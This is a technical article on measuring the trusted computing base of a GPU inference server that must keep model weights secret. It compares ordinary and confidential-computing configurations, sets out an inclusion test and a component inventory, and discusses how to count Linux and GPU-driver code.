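# Measuring the trusted code of an AI inference server by size and vulnerability history

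## What an inference server must trust to protect model weights

The trusted computing base (TCB) of a computer is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure or compromise could break a stated security property. For a server that runs an AI model, one such property is the secrecy of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. An inference node is a server that loads a model's weights and uses them to answer requests, so it has to hold them in usable form while it runs. A lot of software on the node could read them, including drivers, firmware, the core of the operating system and the program that serves the model. Measuring the TCB means finding out how much of this software there is and how many security holes people have found in it so far.

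The example node here is a Linux server that runs one large model on eight NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic of AI models. Asad and Grunseid (2026) used such a machine, with eight B200 GPUs, for the tests in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. One of the models they served, Qwen3.5, has 397 billion parameters in an 8-bit format, or roughly 400 gigabytes of weights. A single B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so the weights have to be split across several GPUs.

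The node can run in two configurations. In the ordinary one, Linux and the serving software run as they would on any rented server. In the confidential one, they run inside a confidential virtual machine (VM), whose memory the CPU protects from the host's operating system and operators. GPU confidential computing extends that protection to data and code on the GPU.

### Where the term comes from

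Concern about trusted code dates from the first computers that many people shared. In October 1967 a task force of the US Defense Science Board, led by Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation, began to study how such machines could protect classified files. Its 1970 report already treated the complexity of operating systems as an obstacle to proving them correct, according to *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a memoir by Marvin Schaefer, an architect of the later American standard. In 1972 a study for the US Air Force by James P. Anderson's company introduced the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data against a list of what that program's user may do. The study required that the monitor be protected from tampering, that no access bypass it, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The last condition introduced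 code size into computer security, as a limit on what people can review rather than a prediction of how many bugs a given amount of code will contain.

The phrase "trusted computing base" (TCB) was in use by 1979. *Proposed Technical Evaluation Criteria for Trusted Computer Systems* (Nibaldi, 1979), written at the MITRE Corporation, a research contractor to the US government, set out draft criteria for grading the internal protections of computers. A month later, *Specification of a Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* (Nibaldi, 1979) defined the TCB as all the access-control mechanisms of an operating system. Its two rules for keeping confidence in the TCB high were to leave out every operation unrelated to security and to use the hardware's own protections as fully as possible.

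The US Department of Defense (1985) drew on the MITRE work for its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book. It defines the TCB as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including hardware and firmware, that together enforce a security policy. The department wanted the term to cover both systems with a small, purpose-built security kernel and systems whose protections were too big or complex to meet Anderson's condition on size. In those bigger systems, the TCB can be the whole machine. The department reserved the lower grades for existing systems to which a maker had added security, reasoning that only testing could show how far to trust them and that no test of something so complex is exhaustive. An inference node running Linux looks much more like one of these systems than like a security kernel.

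The term "trusted computing base" (TCB) is now used a little more broadly than in the Department of Defense's 1985 definition, and the difference matters for weights. The 1985 wording covers protection mechanisms, and a GPU driver is hardly one, since it exists to make the GPU work. But the Department also required protection to hold even if everything outside the TCB is untrustworthy, so a driver that can read the weights has to be inside. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024), a survey of ways to protect work on GPUs, uses the broader sense. For Intel SGX, which isolates a program from the operating system around it, the survey counts every component that helps provide the secure environment, because a vulnerability in any of them would endanger it. What belongs in the TCB still depends on which property is being protected. For example, a bug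 that can only crash the node threatens its availability but not the secrecy of the weights.

### The software on the node and its privileges

Schaefer recalls working in the 1960s on the Q-32, a shared IBM computer without privilege levels. It had no protected memory and let ordinary programs run any instruction, so the hardware could not stop a program from taking over the operating system. When he and a couple of colleagues wanted room for their own work, they wrote a very small program that took over the system, repacked the storage drums holding other users' programs, and altered the system's internal tables. This sometimes crashed the machine.

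Processors now enforce what Nibaldi called domains. Software in a more privileged domain can affect software in a less privileged one, and the hardware limits influence in the other direction. Nibaldi added that the scheme becomes useless once untrusted software runs in the privileged domain, which is a good reason to closely examine any code a GPU vendor adds there.

The example node runs Linux, whose kernel allocates memory and processor time and controls which memory each program can access. The kernel can therefore read the memory of every ordinary program. The kernel-mode driver, the part of the GPU's driver that runs inside the kernel, has the same access, as does its companion, NVIDIA's unified virtual memory (UVM) driver, which moves data between CPU and GPU memory as programs need it. If the node is a virtual machine, it runs on a hypervisor, the software that divides one physical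 machine among several virtual ones. Without special hardware protection, the hypervisor can read everything inside each virtual machine, including its kernel.

The user-mode driver has less power. Its vendor libraries, such as CUDA's, load into an application's own process. They can read what that process can read, and they call the kernel-mode driver for anything more. The serving program is an ordinary application that takes in requests, groups them, and directs the GPUs to compute the answers. Asad and Grunseid's tests included vLLM and SGLang.

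Firmware is software that runs on processors inside a device, so the privilege levels of the server's CPU do not govern it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed a good part of how NVIDIA's firmware behaves by intercepting traffic between the drivers and the chip. The GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor that handles the GPU's start-up and manages its resources, communicates only with the kernel-mode driver. NVIDIA typically bundles the GSP's firmware with the driver and signs it, and another processor on the GPU checks the signature before the firmware starts. This check establishes who made the firmware, but firmware that passes may still contain bugs.

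Outsiders can read the source of NVIDIA's kernel-mode and UVM drivers, but not of the CUDA user-mode driver or the GPU's firmware. Gu and colleagues found six kinds of route by which data moves between a confidential VM and the GPU, but without the closed source they could not determine whether the route that CUDA programs use protects either the secrecy or the integrity of the data.

### The path of the weights

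*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a reference design for serving a model whose weights must stay secret. Its early steps also apply to an ordinary node, though with less protection.

The weights start out encrypted in storage, so software that handles the files at this stage, on a storage server or on the node, can read only ciphertext. To decrypt them, an attacker needs the key, which is held by a key management service (KMS). Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a model owner's administrator account at a cloud provider. With one edit to the KMS access policy, the attacker can decrypt the stored weights, even if all the code on the inference node works correctly.

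The node needs the key to load the model. In the confidential design, it sends the KMS a one-time public key and an attestation document, which is a hardware-signed statement identifying the running software. The KMS checks the document and encrypts its reply with the public key, so only the identified software can decrypt it. An ordinary node may instead present a stored credential, so any program that can read the credential can also request the key. A loader program then decrypts the weights. The loader and its cryptographic library can read the decrypted weights, and in the ordinary configuration so can every more privileged layer.

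With present methods, an inference server must decrypt the weights to use them, because operations such as matrix multiplication, which combine the weights with the user's input, require the actual numbers. Homomorphic encryption techniques can compute on data that stays encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that they are not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference.

So the weights now sit in CPU memory as plaintext. On an ordinary node, Asad and Grunseid point out, the hypervisor, the host operating system, a sufficiently privileged tenant or someone with physical access can read them there. Spelled out as software, that is a long list:

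- the serving program and every library in its process, the user-mode driver among them
- the kernel and all of its drivers, including those that have nothing to do with the GPU
- the hypervisor, if there is one
- the server's boot firmware, part of which remains active after start-up with more privilege than the kernel
- the firmware of devices such as network cards, which can read memory without the CPU's involvement unless the system restricts what they can reach

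The serving program then asks the user-mode driver to copy the weights to the GPUs, using memory and channels that the kernel-mode driver has set up. Copy engines on each GPU move the data across PCIe, the connection between CPU and GPU. The data is unencrypted on an ordinary node, but the confidential configuration encrypts it. Asad and Grunseid traced the CPU's share of the encryption to OpenSSL, a general-purpose cryptography library, so OpenSSL also handles the weights in plaintext.

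The weights are plaintext again in GPU memory, because the GPU cannot process them otherwise. Gu and colleagues write that on an ordinary node, host administrators can freely read this memory through address ranges that the GPU exposes over PCIe. Any host software with administrator rights can therefore read it too. The GSP's firmware can also access it. Even with confidential mode on, Gu and colleagues recorded the kernel-mode driver reading GPU memory through the GSP 453 times during the life of one virtual machine. Nothing suggests that these reads included a model's weights, but they show that the firmware can access the kind of memory where the weights would be.

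Ranking components by privilege is misleading for the serving program, which has the least privilege of anything on the node but can read the weights because it loaded them. It also processes text from strangers all day, and an attacker who takes full control of it may not need to attack the kernel. The program relies on a good deal of other people's code, too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention the container image it starts from, a language interpreter such as Python, and precompiled libraries, any of which could expose the weights through a bug or a malicious update. They recommend starting from an empty image and adding only the libraries the program requires.

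### Why people measure trusted code

The Department of Defense wrote its criteria to give users a yardstick for trust, show manufacturers what to build, and give buyers requirements to put in their specifications. People now measure TCBs for much the same reasons, including to compare designs. Wang and Oswald call TCB size a common metric for judging trusted execution environments, the hardware-isolated areas of which a confidential VM is one type. But they also say that comparing two designs by size alone is unreasonable.

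These measurements can also direct audits, by showing anyone with a limited budget for code review how much code there is and which parts have a history of vulnerabilities. The design from Pattern Labs and Anthropic relies heavily on review. The model's owner, the server provider and the users who send it data must all be able to read the source of the program that decrypts the weights, so that each can confirm that the program leaks nothing. This is reasonable to ask for a small loader, but reviewing everything on the example node, including Linux, would be far more work.

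Measurements of trusted code could also inform security requirements. RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels. The top two cover attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable states. For those two levels, according to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the report calls on developers to specify, audit and sign the code inside the protected environment before it runs. This does not limit the amount of code. A limit would be easy to write, but it would be useful only if the amount of code tracked actual security risk.

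The common assumption is that less trusted code means less risk, and that is a claim to test.

The usual measure of a component's size is source lines of code (SLOC), not counting blank lines and comments. For a closed binary, which the vendor delivers without source code, the measure is bytes of machine code. A component's vulnerability history is the number of its CVEs, which are entries in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list. Authorised organisations, often the makers of the products, record one vulnerability per entry.

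## Which components belong in the count

Counting lines or CVEs requires a list of the components in the TCB. That list depends on the asset being protected, the property of it that matters, and the attacker, so all three must be specified first.

Whether a component belongs in the TCB depends on the asset being protected. In the service described in Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), an API server converts a user's prompt into tokens, and an inference server runs the model on them. Both servers handle the prompt in plaintext, but only the inference server receives the model's weights. The API server is therefore in the TCB for prompts but not for weights.

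The choice of attacker matters just as much. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* describes two threat models for the Linux kernel. In the older one, developers trust the hardware, firmware and bootloaders, and expect attacks from ordinary programs and from outside, such as over a network. The newer one, for confidential VMs, adds the host as a possible attacker. They argue that a host exposes so much software to attack that a VM is safer if it does not have to trust the host, though they do not assume that hosts are malicious.

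### An inclusion test

One question can settle most cases: if an attacker controlled this component and nothing else, could they read the weights?

Controlling a component means being able to use all of its access, including access its normal job doesn't require. "Nothing else" means that every other component works as its makers intended. Without that condition, the test would count almost any component, since someone who controls an office printer can reach the weights if enough other components are broken. When an attack also needs a bug in a second component, the component with the bug is the one to count.

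The attacker keeps whatever the threat model grants at the start. For the example node, that includes the ability to send requests to the model and a copy of the encrypted weights, because encrypting stored files only makes sense if somebody might steal them. The key management service (KMS) never handles the weights, but anyone who controls it can decrypt the stolen copy, so the KMS belongs in the count.

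*OpenPcc* (2026), a design for confidential AI services, starts from a similar judgement about existing ones. It lists the operator's hypervisor, host kernel, telemetry pipeline and administrative interfaces as components that could each compromise a user's data. Telemetry may not belong in the count when the concern is the model's weights, because a logging program that copies every prompt but has no administrator rights does not expose them.

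The test is crude because it only gives a yes or a no. A firmware routine that runs once at start-up counts the same as code that parses requests from untrusted users all day. The test doesn't show how much of the trusted code an attacker can reach, which is a separate measurement.

### The ordinary node

In its ordinary configuration, the example node runs Linux directly on the hardware, with no hypervisor. The serving program, vLLM, runs in a container, which packages a program with its libraries but shares the host's kernel.

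The kernel passes the test, and so do all of its drivers, even the one for a network card, because they share its access to memory. The user-mode driver counts because it shares the serving program's process, and the GPU's firmware counts because it runs on the GSP, which can access GPU memory. Container tools count because they usually run with administrator rights and they start the serving program. Whoever controls them can read the program's memory or start a modified copy instead.

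The count should include the boot firmware and the software of the baseboard management controller (BMC), which are easy to forget because they sit underneath the operating system. Boot firmware checks the signature of the bootloader, which then loads the kernel, so an attacker who controls the firmware can skip the check and start an altered kernel. The BMC is a second, small computer on the motherboard, with its own memory and network connection, that technicians use to manage servers remotely. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that a technician who logs in to the BMC gets full access to the node, including a virtual screen and keyboard and the ability to update the firmware of both the server and its GPUs.

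Few components fail the test, but a storage server that holds only ciphertext does, and so does a gateway that only passes users' requests to the node. For the node itself, the TCB is more or less the whole machine, a possibility the Department of Defense allowed for in 1985.

### What the confidential configuration removes

The confidential configuration puts the serving program inside one confidential VM on the same server and gives that VM all eight GPUs. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists the parts of such a system. The host runs Linux with KVM and QEMU, which together act as the hypervisor. The VM starts from OVMF, a virtual version of boot firmware, and runs a locked-down copy of Ubuntu Linux. The CPU must be able to protect the VM's memory, and Asad and Grunseid used Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) for this. The attacker now also starts with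 control of the host, because confidential computing is designed for that situation.

Controlling the host is no longer enough to obtain the weights. The CPU encrypts the VM's memory, and Asad and Grunseid explain that neither the hypervisor nor the host operating system ever has the keys. Data sent to the GPUs passes through "bounce buffers", areas of shared memory that hold only ciphertext, and a firewall in each GPU blocks the host from the memory region that holds the VM's data. The TCB therefore excludes the host kernel, its drivers, the hypervisor and the people who administer them.

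The count also excludes the BMC. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, a GPU in confidential mode closes every management path that could reach a tenant's data and reports little beyond the card's health, while the CPU's encryption protects the VM's main memory.

Blackwell, the B200's generation, encrypts traffic over NVLink, which connects the GPUs. Hopper, the previous generation, leaves this traffic unencrypted in its eight-GPU confidential mode, so hardware on that path could read any weights that crossed it.

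The server's boot firmware is harder to classify. Gu and colleagues describe a threat model in which the attacker may control it, which should put it outside the TCB. But according to NVIDIA's component list, platform firmware also helps set up memory encryption and the CPU's other protections. Leaving the firmware out of the count is safe only if the CPU independently checks those settings.

### What stays and what enters

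Intel defines the TCB of a Linux guest under TDX as the Intel platform, the TDX module and the software stack inside the guest. The TDX module, which manages the protected VMs, is not in an ordinary node's TCB. The guest runs mostly the same software as an ordinary node: a Linux kernel, NVIDIA's drivers, CUDA's libraries and the serving program. Gu and colleagues call the confidential VM a critical component of the TCB because it holds the sensitive code and data before they go to the GPU and has full rights to configure it.

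Confidential computing may therefore remove less trusted code than expected. The trusted code includes one Linux kernel on both the ordinary node and the confidential node, though not the same copy. A customer who previously rented an ordinary VM had to trust two kernels, the host's and the guest's, so for that customer the confidential configuration does remove a whole kernel. Anyone reporting how much code confidential computing removes needs to state whether the baseline is the ordinary node or the ordinary VM. The guest's kernel could also be a smaller build, since it does not need drivers for most of the server's physical devices.

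The guest kernel must also handle inputs from a hostile host. Reshetova and Bilbao include both malformed data sent through any interface the kernel reads and well-formed but harmful data, such as a false time or predictable input to the random number generator.

Other designs trust different components. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that treating an entire VM as the protected environment adds an operating system and services to the TCB that a leaner design could leave out. Anthropic is working on such a design, in which a small loader in a separate VM is the only software that sees decrypted data, and most of the inference server is untrusted. But not all accelerators fully support confidential computing, so Anthropic still relies on its compute providers for the hypervisor and physical security. Its design keeps the hypervisor in the TCB and removes most of the serving software, which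 is roughly the reverse of the example node.

The TCB also includes the components that handle attestation and key release. The verifier decides whether to accept a node's attestation evidence. It never touches the weights, but an attacker who controls it can approve a fake node, and the KMS will then send that node the key. The online service that distributes NVIDIA's reference measurements is outside the TCB. NVIDIA signs the measurement files and the verifier checks the signatures, so an attacker who controls only the service gains little. The keys that sign them are in the TCB, because whoever holds those keys can make altered firmware look genuine.

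The KMS can run at the cloud provider, on the model owner's machine, or inside the protected environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring it to run inside the protected environment, which would add the KMS's code to the software in the guest.

### What NVIDIA excludes

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* promises that nobody with privileged access to the infrastructure should be able to see weights, keys or decrypted memory through normal platform control. It also lists what the design does not protect against:

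- a malicious guest image supplied by the model provider
- vulnerable inference code inside the confidential VM
- logging of users' data by the application
- a compromised administrator of attestation or key release
- side channels, which reveal secrets indirectly, for example through timing
- physical attack
- denial of service

Some of these matter much less for weights than for prompts. A model provider that supplies a malicious image already has the weights, and an application that logs prompts and answers does not log the weights. Vulnerable inference code is a much bigger problem. If an attacker sends a request that exploits a bug in vLLM and takes control of it, the attacker is inside the VM, where the serving program can read plaintext. Memory encryption does not stop this, because the CPU decrypts memory for whatever runs in the VM.

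NVIDIA's two documents differ on physical attacks. The threat model excludes all of them. Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude only sophisticated attacks and count basic ones as in scope, such as inserting a device on the PCIe or memory bus to record traffic. Gu and colleagues give opening a chip to probe its internal connections as an example of a sophisticated attack. A buyer worried about people with physical access would need to ask NVIDIA which document applies.

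There is a similar disagreement about side channels, which Reshetova and Bilbao include in the attack surface of a confidential guest. Side channels can fit the inclusion test if the leak counts as a fault in the CPU or GPU, both of which are in the TCB anyway. But lines of code and bytes of firmware would be poor measures of that kind of fault.

### How much of the GPU outsiders can inspect

Most of what outsiders know about the trusted parts of the GPU comes from NVIDIA's descriptions, which Gu and colleagues tried to check. They modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record what passed through them, loaded altered libraries to watch the closed CUDA software indirectly, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

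Gu and colleagues identified three security-relevant processors on the GPU. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the signature on the firmware that starts the GSP. The GSP then negotiates encryption keys with the kernel-mode driver. The third processor, SEC2, decrypts incoming data and appears to create the protected memory region and sign the GPU's attestation reports. An NVIDIA talk attributed attestation to the FSP, whereas the patents attribute it to SEC2, and Gu and colleagues could not establish which is right. Both processors belong in the inventory either way, because both are inside the trusted boundary.

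Gu and colleagues' work on session keys is useful for deciding which components to include. They counted 44 keys protecting traffic between the VM and the GPU, all derived from a secret that the kernel-mode driver negotiates with the GSP. CUDA's user-mode driver gets its keys from the kernel-mode driver. An attacker who controlled the kernel-mode driver inside the guest could therefore decrypt the traffic as well as read the guest's memory.

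Gu and colleagues also tested the GPU's firewall from the host by reading all 16 megabytes of control registers, four bytes at a time. With confidential mode on, 99.78% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned zero. Another 1,042 still returned values, and they could not tell whether those registers pose a risk because NVIDIA does not publish the specifications.

The researchers found some leakage on five of the six kinds of route between the VM and the GPU. Commands to the GSP, for example, are encrypted, but the pointers that organise their queue are not, so a hostile host might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. The timing of large transfers also revealed something about their size. None of these leaks exposed a model's weights. The sixth route, the closed CUDA one, carries the weights, and the researchers could only infer how NVIDIA protects them.

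Their tests also covered only one H100, a Hopper GPU, at a time, on a server with AMD processors. The server did not support confidential computing across several GPUs, and their reading of the driver suggests that Blackwell GPUs can start the GSP differently. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about the example node's eight Blackwell GPUs. When closed firmware might be able to read the weights and no outsider can check, the cautious choice is to include it in the count.

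### Hard cases

Whether a network driver belongs in the count depends on its privileges, not on the data it normally handles. The confidential node has two network drivers, one on the host and one in the guest. The guest encrypts its network traffic before placing it in shared memory, so the host's driver handles only ciphertext. That driver also cannot reach the guest's private memory, so it is excluded. The guest's driver may handle the same ciphertext, but it is included because it runs inside the guest's kernel, and an attacker who controlled it could read everything in the VM.

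*OpenPcc* concludes that its gateway does not need hardware protection, because the gateway forwards encrypted requests but holds no session keys and never handles plaintext.

The compiler that built the loader belongs in the count, even if it was used months earlier and is not on the node, because an attacker who controlled it could have inserted code into the loader that sends out the decrypted weights. This risk is realistic. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk about build tools for SGX programs that developers downloaded over an unencrypted connection, which gave attackers on the network a chance to tamper with the tools.

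One remedy is a reproducible build, in which several parties compile the same source and compare the results. This can expose a tampered build machine, but not a tampered compiler if everyone uses the same one, because the results will still match.

It makes sense to count build tools separately. A user's request cannot reach the compiler, so adding its lines to those of the serving program would mix two different risks. Including build tools would also make the list very long, since another compiler had to build the compiler.

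**A component that can stop the service but read nothing stays out of the count.** The host of a confidential VM can cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the VM. NVIDIA trusts the platform operator for availability but not with the weights, and the test likewise excludes the host. A program that logs requests for decryption keys is a slightly less clear case. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend such logging, and an attacker who disabled it would make a theft harder to notice. But disabling it would not let the attacker read the weights, so the logger stays out unless it has other access.

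### The inventory

The table applies the test to both configurations. It includes administrators, even though they have no line count, because leaving them out would hide much of what the confidential configuration changes.

| Component | Ordinary node | Confidential node | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host Linux kernel and its drivers | In | Out | The CPU encrypts the VM's memory against the host |
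| Hypervisor (KVM and QEMU) | Absent | Out | Same as for the host kernel |
| Guest Linux kernel and its drivers | Absent | In | Can read all memory in the VM |
| NVIDIA kernel-mode and UVM drivers | In, on the host | In, inside the guest | Run with kernel privileges |
| User-mode driver (CUDA libraries) | In | In | Runs in the serving program's process |
| Serving program and its libraries | In | In | Handles plaintext weights |
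| Container tools | In | In only if they run inside the guest | Usually have administrator rights |
| GPU firmware | In | In | Can access GPU memory or the keys that protect it |
| NVLink connections | In | Out if encryption runs from GPU to GPU | May carry weights between GPUs |
| Server boot firmware | In | Out if the CPU checks its settings | Can start an altered host kernel |
| Virtual boot firmware (OVMF) | Absent | In | Starts the guest kernel |
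| Server-management controller (BMC) | In | Out | Confidential mode closes its paths to tenant data |
| CPU security firmware, including the TDX module | Not in use for VM isolation | In | Enforces the VM's isolation |
| CPU and GPU hardware | In | In | Computes on plaintext weights |
| Attestation verifier | Absent | In | Can approve a fake node |
| Key management service | In | In | Can decrypt a stolen copy of the weights |
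| NVIDIA's signing keys | In | In | Can make altered firmware look genuine |
| Host administrators | In | Out | Keep control of availability only |
| Key-release administrators | In | In | Can grant themselves the decryption key |
| Compiler and build tools | In, separate tally | In, separate tally | Can insert code before deployment |
| Storage for encrypted weights | Out | Out | Holds only ciphertext |
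| Request gateway | Out | Out | Has no access to the weights |

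## Counting lines of source code

People count different things as lines of code. A physical line is any line in a file, whereas a source line (SLOC) is neither blank nor only a comment. A logical statement is one instruction in the programming language, however many lines it takes up. This invented C function copies a block of data:

```c
/* Copy one block of weights
   into a buffer. */
int copy_block(void *dst, const void *src,
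               size_t n)
{
    if (n > MAX_BLOCK) return -1;

    memcpy(dst, src, n); blocks++;
    return 0;
}
```

The function has ten physical lines. Two are comments and one is blank, which leaves seven source lines. It has five logical statements: the `if` test, two returns, the copy and the addition to `blocks`. Putting the function's heading and opening brace on one line would cut the source lines from seven to five without changing what the program does. The number of statements would stay at five, so statements are the better measure in principle. But a tool has to parse the language to count them, and its users have to agree on details such as whether the function's heading is a statement. The figures for kernels and drivers below are all physical or source lines.

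### What the counting tools include

The widely used tool cloc identifies each file's language, mostly from the file name, and then classifies each line as code, comment or blank. It counts a line with both code and a comment as code.

A header is a file of shared definitions. The compiler inserts its text into every source file that includes it, possibly thousands of times in one build, but the cloc tool counts it only once. The tool does not generally distinguish generated files from handwritten ones, so it counts generated headers in full if they are in the directory. It counts files created during the build only if it is run afterwards.

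Different tools can give quite different totals for the same files. In June 2026 the technology writer sk, in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, ran four of them on one copy of Linux 7.2-rc1, a test version of the kernel:

| Tool | Total lines | Lines classed as code |
|---|---|---|
| wc | 43,179,595 | Does not separate them |
| tokei | 42,584,526 | 32,359,896 |
| scc | 42,582,367 | 32,451,089 |
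| cloc | 40,416,242 | 30,509,981 |

Most of the gap between cloc and the others comes from Device Tree files, which describe the hardware of particular circuit boards. By default cloc does not recognise these files, so it skips about 2.1 million lines. The tools also recognise comments differently. In the kernel's assembly files, cloc counts 230,030 lines of code and scc counts 285,665.

A lot of what these tools count as code never runs. The cloc total includes about 554,000 lines of JSON data, 541,000 lines of documentation and 56,000 lines of SVG drawings. Counting only C, headers, assembly and Rust, the languages the kernel itself is written in, reduces the total from 30.5 million lines to 28.4 million.

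Published line counts for Linux are hard to interpret without their counting rules. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (2025) reported 40,063,856 lines for Linux 6.14-rc1. About a year later, Phoronix reported 39.2 million for Linux 7.0-rc1, which is the larger kernel, so the two counts must have followed different rules. Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026) attributed a count of 43 million to cloc, but in sk's test only wc, which counts every line of every file, gave a total that high.

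This confusion is not new. *Kernel Log* (Webster, 2008) relayed a count of 6,399,191 source lines for a kernel whose files had about 9 million lines in total. That is 71%, almost exactly the ratio of cloc's code lines to wc's total lines for Linux 7.2.

### The source tree, the build and the running kernel

Even a careful count of the whole source tree is a poor measure of the code that one server runs. Heise Online's *Zahlen, bitte! Linux* puts the drivers alone at around 25 million lines, and many of them are for hardware that an inference node could never contain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026), a developer proposed in April 2026 to remove nearly 28,000 lines of network code for ISA and PCMCIA cards, which are decades old and have barely any users. A machine with eight B200s runs none of that code, nor any of the code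 for other processor families. The code specific to x86 processors comes to less than half a million lines.

Kurmus, Tartler and colleagues (2013), in *Attack Surface Metrics and Automated Compile-Time OS Kernel Tailoring*, object to total SLOC as a measure of trusted code because the compiler skips much of the source under any given configuration and turns much of the rest into modules, separate pieces that the kernel may never load. We can therefore count three sets of code, each contained in the one before: the whole source tree, the files that the compiler processes, and the code in memory on a particular server.

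A configuration file determines which code the compiler processes. When Kurmus and colleagues wrote, Linux had more than 11,000 configuration options. The makers of Linux distributions don't know what their users will need, so they enable as many features as they can. Their kernels are probably closer to the largest possible build than to one made for a single server.

The size of that largest build can be estimated from *Klever* (2023), a paper on software for verifying C programs. *Klever* reports that Linux 5.12-rc3, configured to build as much as possible as modules, produced more than 8,000 of them, averaging about 1,700 lines each, for a total of roughly 14 million lines. This excludes the core of the kernel, which is always in memory. The total is about half of the 28.4 million lines in the newer 7.2 tree, although Linux grew a good deal between the two versions.

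The code loaded into memory is much smaller still. According to *Klever*, typical personal computers load several hundred modules. If an inference node loads 300 to 500 modules of average size, they add between 0.5 and 0.85 million lines to the core. This estimate is crude, partly because module sizes are so uneven. Half of the modules in the *Klever* build have 500 lines or fewer, so a server's total depends largely on whether it loads a few of the largest ones.

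Counting only the modules loaded at one moment can leave out code that an attacker could use. Linux can load some modules on demand, when a program asks for a feature that needs them, and an attacker may control that program. Kurmus and colleagues cite a 2010 vulnerability in reliable datagram sockets, a rarely used type of network connection, that let attackers read and write the kernel's memory. An administrator who had never used the feature could still have been exposed. The count should therefore include any module that the server would load on request, unless the administrator has turned module loading off.

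A server also does not run all the code it loads, and the code it does run depends on its programs. According to *MultiK* (2019), a paper on specialised kernels, the web server Apache and the image-processing program ImageMagick share only about 20% of the kernel code they use. A kernel that can serve both therefore contains code that a server running only one of them does not use. This unused code remains part of the TCB until someone shows that an attacker cannot trigger it.

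An operator can replace these estimates with a direct count. After a build, a script in the kernel's source tree can list every C file that the compiler processed, and cloc accepts that list instead of a directory. The build directory also records which files went into each module, and `lsmod` lists the modules that a running server has loaded. The simplest rule for headers is to count each one once if any file on the list includes it.

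### Drivers for NVIDIA and AMD accelerators

NVIDIA's own driver is not part of the Linux tree, so it needs a separate count. NVIDIA ships it as five kernel modules, including the core driver, the UVM driver and modules for displays. The open and proprietary versions of these modules come from the same underlying source, so one count is a guide to both.

Debian, a Linux distribution, publishes source-line counts for its packages. Debian's *nvidia-open-gpu-kernel-modules 555.58.02-2* lists 1,149,014 source lines of C and 23,369 of C++, or 1.17 million in total. Debian's *nvidia-open-gpu-kernel-modules 535.261.03-1*, which covers an older branch of the driver, lists 1.06 million in the same two languages. The B200 needs a newer branch than either, so the driver on the example node is probably a bit larger.

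A lower figure, 935,000 lines, is also cited as the size of NVIDIA's first open release in May 2022. It appears in *NVIDIA Open GPU Kernel Modules Comprehensive Source Code Analysis*, but that analysis examined a version from October 2025. The total is the sum of four rounded minimums (200,000, 150,000, 500,000 and 85,000). The analysis also lists one file, `nv.c`, at 159,862 lines, but the whole module that contains it at only 38,762. The larger number may well be the file's size in bytes. Debian's counts are safer to use.

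The relative size of NVIDIA's 1.17-million-line driver depends on which kernel count it is compared with. Debian's *linux 6.17.9-1* lists 27 million source lines of C and assembly for the whole Linux tree, and the driver equals about 4% of that. But the driver has more source than the estimate above gives for all the other modules on the node combined. Some of that source is for older GPUs and displays, so one server uses only part of the driver's tree, too. The driver is still likely to be the largest single addition to an inference node's kernel.

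AMD's driver, amdgpu, is part of the Linux tree and supports both the company's consumer graphics cards and its Instinct accelerators for data centres. *Modern AMD Graphics Driver Surpasses Six Million Lines Of Code*, LinuxBot's summary of figures from Phoronix, puts the driver at over six million lines, or 15% of all the code in Linux 7.0-rc1. By 7.2-rc1 it had reached about 6.35 million, according to sk. The example node has NVIDIA GPUs, so counting the whole Linux tree would include six million lines of driver code for AMD GPUs and leave out NVIDIA's own driver.

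Most of amdgpu is headers. Ferramentas Linux's *The Linux Kernel's Colossus* (2026), a blog post that repeats the Phoronix count, gives about 4.4 million lines of headers and 1.6 million of C. AMD's internal tools generate many of the headers from the hardware's specification, separately for each new GPU. A typical line names the address of a register or a group of bits inside a register, which is a small storage cell through which the driver controls the chip.

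The amdgpu driver has six million lines with its headers and 1.6 million without them. Counting the headers makes AMD's driver about five times the size of NVIDIA's, rather than about 1.4 times. Even the lower ratio is unfair to AMD, because Debian's figure for NVIDIA, which includes headers, leaves out blank lines and comments, while the AMD figures may include them.

The argument for excluding generated headers is that they contain almost no logic. When the driver uses one of the names, the compiler replaces it with the number, and unused names add nothing to the machine code. The scc tool roughly estimates how much logic a file contains by counting branches, the points where a program can take different paths. In sk's results for the whole kernel, headers contain 30% of the lines of C code but only 2.5% of the branches.

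A wrong number in a header can make the driver write to the wrong register, which could matter for security on a GPU. People also write some headers by hand, and some of those contain working functions, so leaving out every header goes too far. The best practice is to report amdgpu with and without its headers and to say which figure goes into any total. The figure without headers is much closer to the truth for comparing how much code reviewers must read and understand. A script can check millions of register definitions against the specification, but nobody can check 1.6 million lines of ordinary C that way.

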